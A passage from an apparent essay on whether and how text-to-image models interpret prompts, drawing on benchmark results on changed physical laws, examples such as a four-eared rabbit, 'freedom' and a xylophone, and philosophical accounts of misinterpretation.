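| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Google made both Nano Banana Pro and the judge, but Nano Banana Pro also led on the changed laws when a Qwen model was the judge. The scoring method slightly exaggerates the drop, because a scenario's changed versions automatically got zero if a model did badly on the real version.

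Lei and colleagues attribute much of the drop to associations learned from training pictures. To test this, they replaced the names of objects and properties with descriptions, which should weaken those associations. Scores rose for all ten open models, but by 0.09 at most. In a separate test with simple symbols, no model scored above 0.61 even under ordinary rules. The learned associations therefore seem to be only part of the problem, and the models also have trouble applying rules of any kind.

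A correct picture of a four-eared rabbit is good evidence that a system can combine concepts in ways that are rare in its training pictures, and it counts against the idea that the system only looks up familiar scenes. But it doesn't show which internal states produced the ears, or that the system identified whether the user wanted a cartoon, a medical illustration or a test of its abilities. Davis had also been publishing such requests since 2022, so developers may have trained on them.

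### "Freedom" has no single correct picture

Anyone can check a picture of a rabbit by counting its ears, but there is no similar way to check whether a bird is the correct picture of freedom. One painter might choose a bird, another a broken chain or an empty road, and each could defend the choice. The question of how a model interpreted "freedom" may not have a single answer.

The same can be true of a human illustrator. If someone asks her whether the gull she drew stands for freedom to travel or freedom from other people's rules, she may reply that she never decided. But other facts about her limit what she could have meant. She may have rejected a sketch of a caged bird, and she would have drawn something different for a prison charity than for an airline.

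Researchers can look for comparable facts about a generator. Suppose a model is given the prompt "freedom" with 100 different seeds and produces 60 pictures of birds, 25 of crowds and 15 of mountains. Those proportions are a fact about the model, and so is any change in them when the user adds "for a prison charity" to the prompt, though no single picture is the model's interpretation of the word. Some pictures would also be wrong for "freedom", such as one of a person in a windowless cell with nothing to suggest escape.

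The comparison with the illustrator does not help explain why the model drew a bird rather than a crowd on one occasion. In a bare diffusion model, the reason may be the starting noise. If the illustrator had tossed a coin to choose between two finished sketches, the chosen sketch would still be a picture of freedom, but it would make no sense to ask what she meant by choosing it over the other.

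### Misinterpretations and odd outputs

A system misinterprets a prompt only if its picture fits a wrong reading of that prompt. D'Armenio and colleagues asked DALL-E for a man picking up a xylophone from the ground, and it drew him playing the instrument. They suggest that it may have misinterpreted "pick up" as learning a skill. But pictures of people with xylophones probably show them playing the instrument more often than lifting it, so DALL-E may have drawn the usual scene regardless of the verb. Changing the verb to "lifts" or "drops" would help to distinguish these explanations. A misreading would be the better explanation if the man played only when the prompt said "picks up". If he still played when the verb changed, the double meaning of "picks up" would not be needed to explain the picture.

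Some prompts allow two readings. One prompt in the Astral Codex Ten bet was for a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat". *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that the human graders agreed the hat most likely belonged on the cat. A picture with the hat on the man could reflect the less likely reading, or a tendency to put hats on people. A prompt stating that the cat is wearing the hat would distinguish between these explanations.

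A model can also interpret a prompt correctly and still produce the wrong picture. In Davis's July tests, ChatGPT agreed that a cup full of open holes couldn't hold coffee and proposed an inner lining. It then drew the cup with no visible lining. Its written reply fit what Davis wanted, so the failure came in carrying out the plan.

Philosophers differ on what makes a misreading the system's own mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training must have given the system a function that it can perform wrongly. Otherwise, the picture is wrong only by the user's standard. On Dennett's view, the mistake would be the system's own if assuming the misreading helped us predict what the system draws next.

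Odd outputs, such as Loab and the woman's face beside the two yellows, don't fit any reading of the prompt that people can find. To call Loab a misinterpretation, someone would have to say what the program took Swanson's negated logo prompt to mean, and then use that reading to predict its pictures for other prompts.
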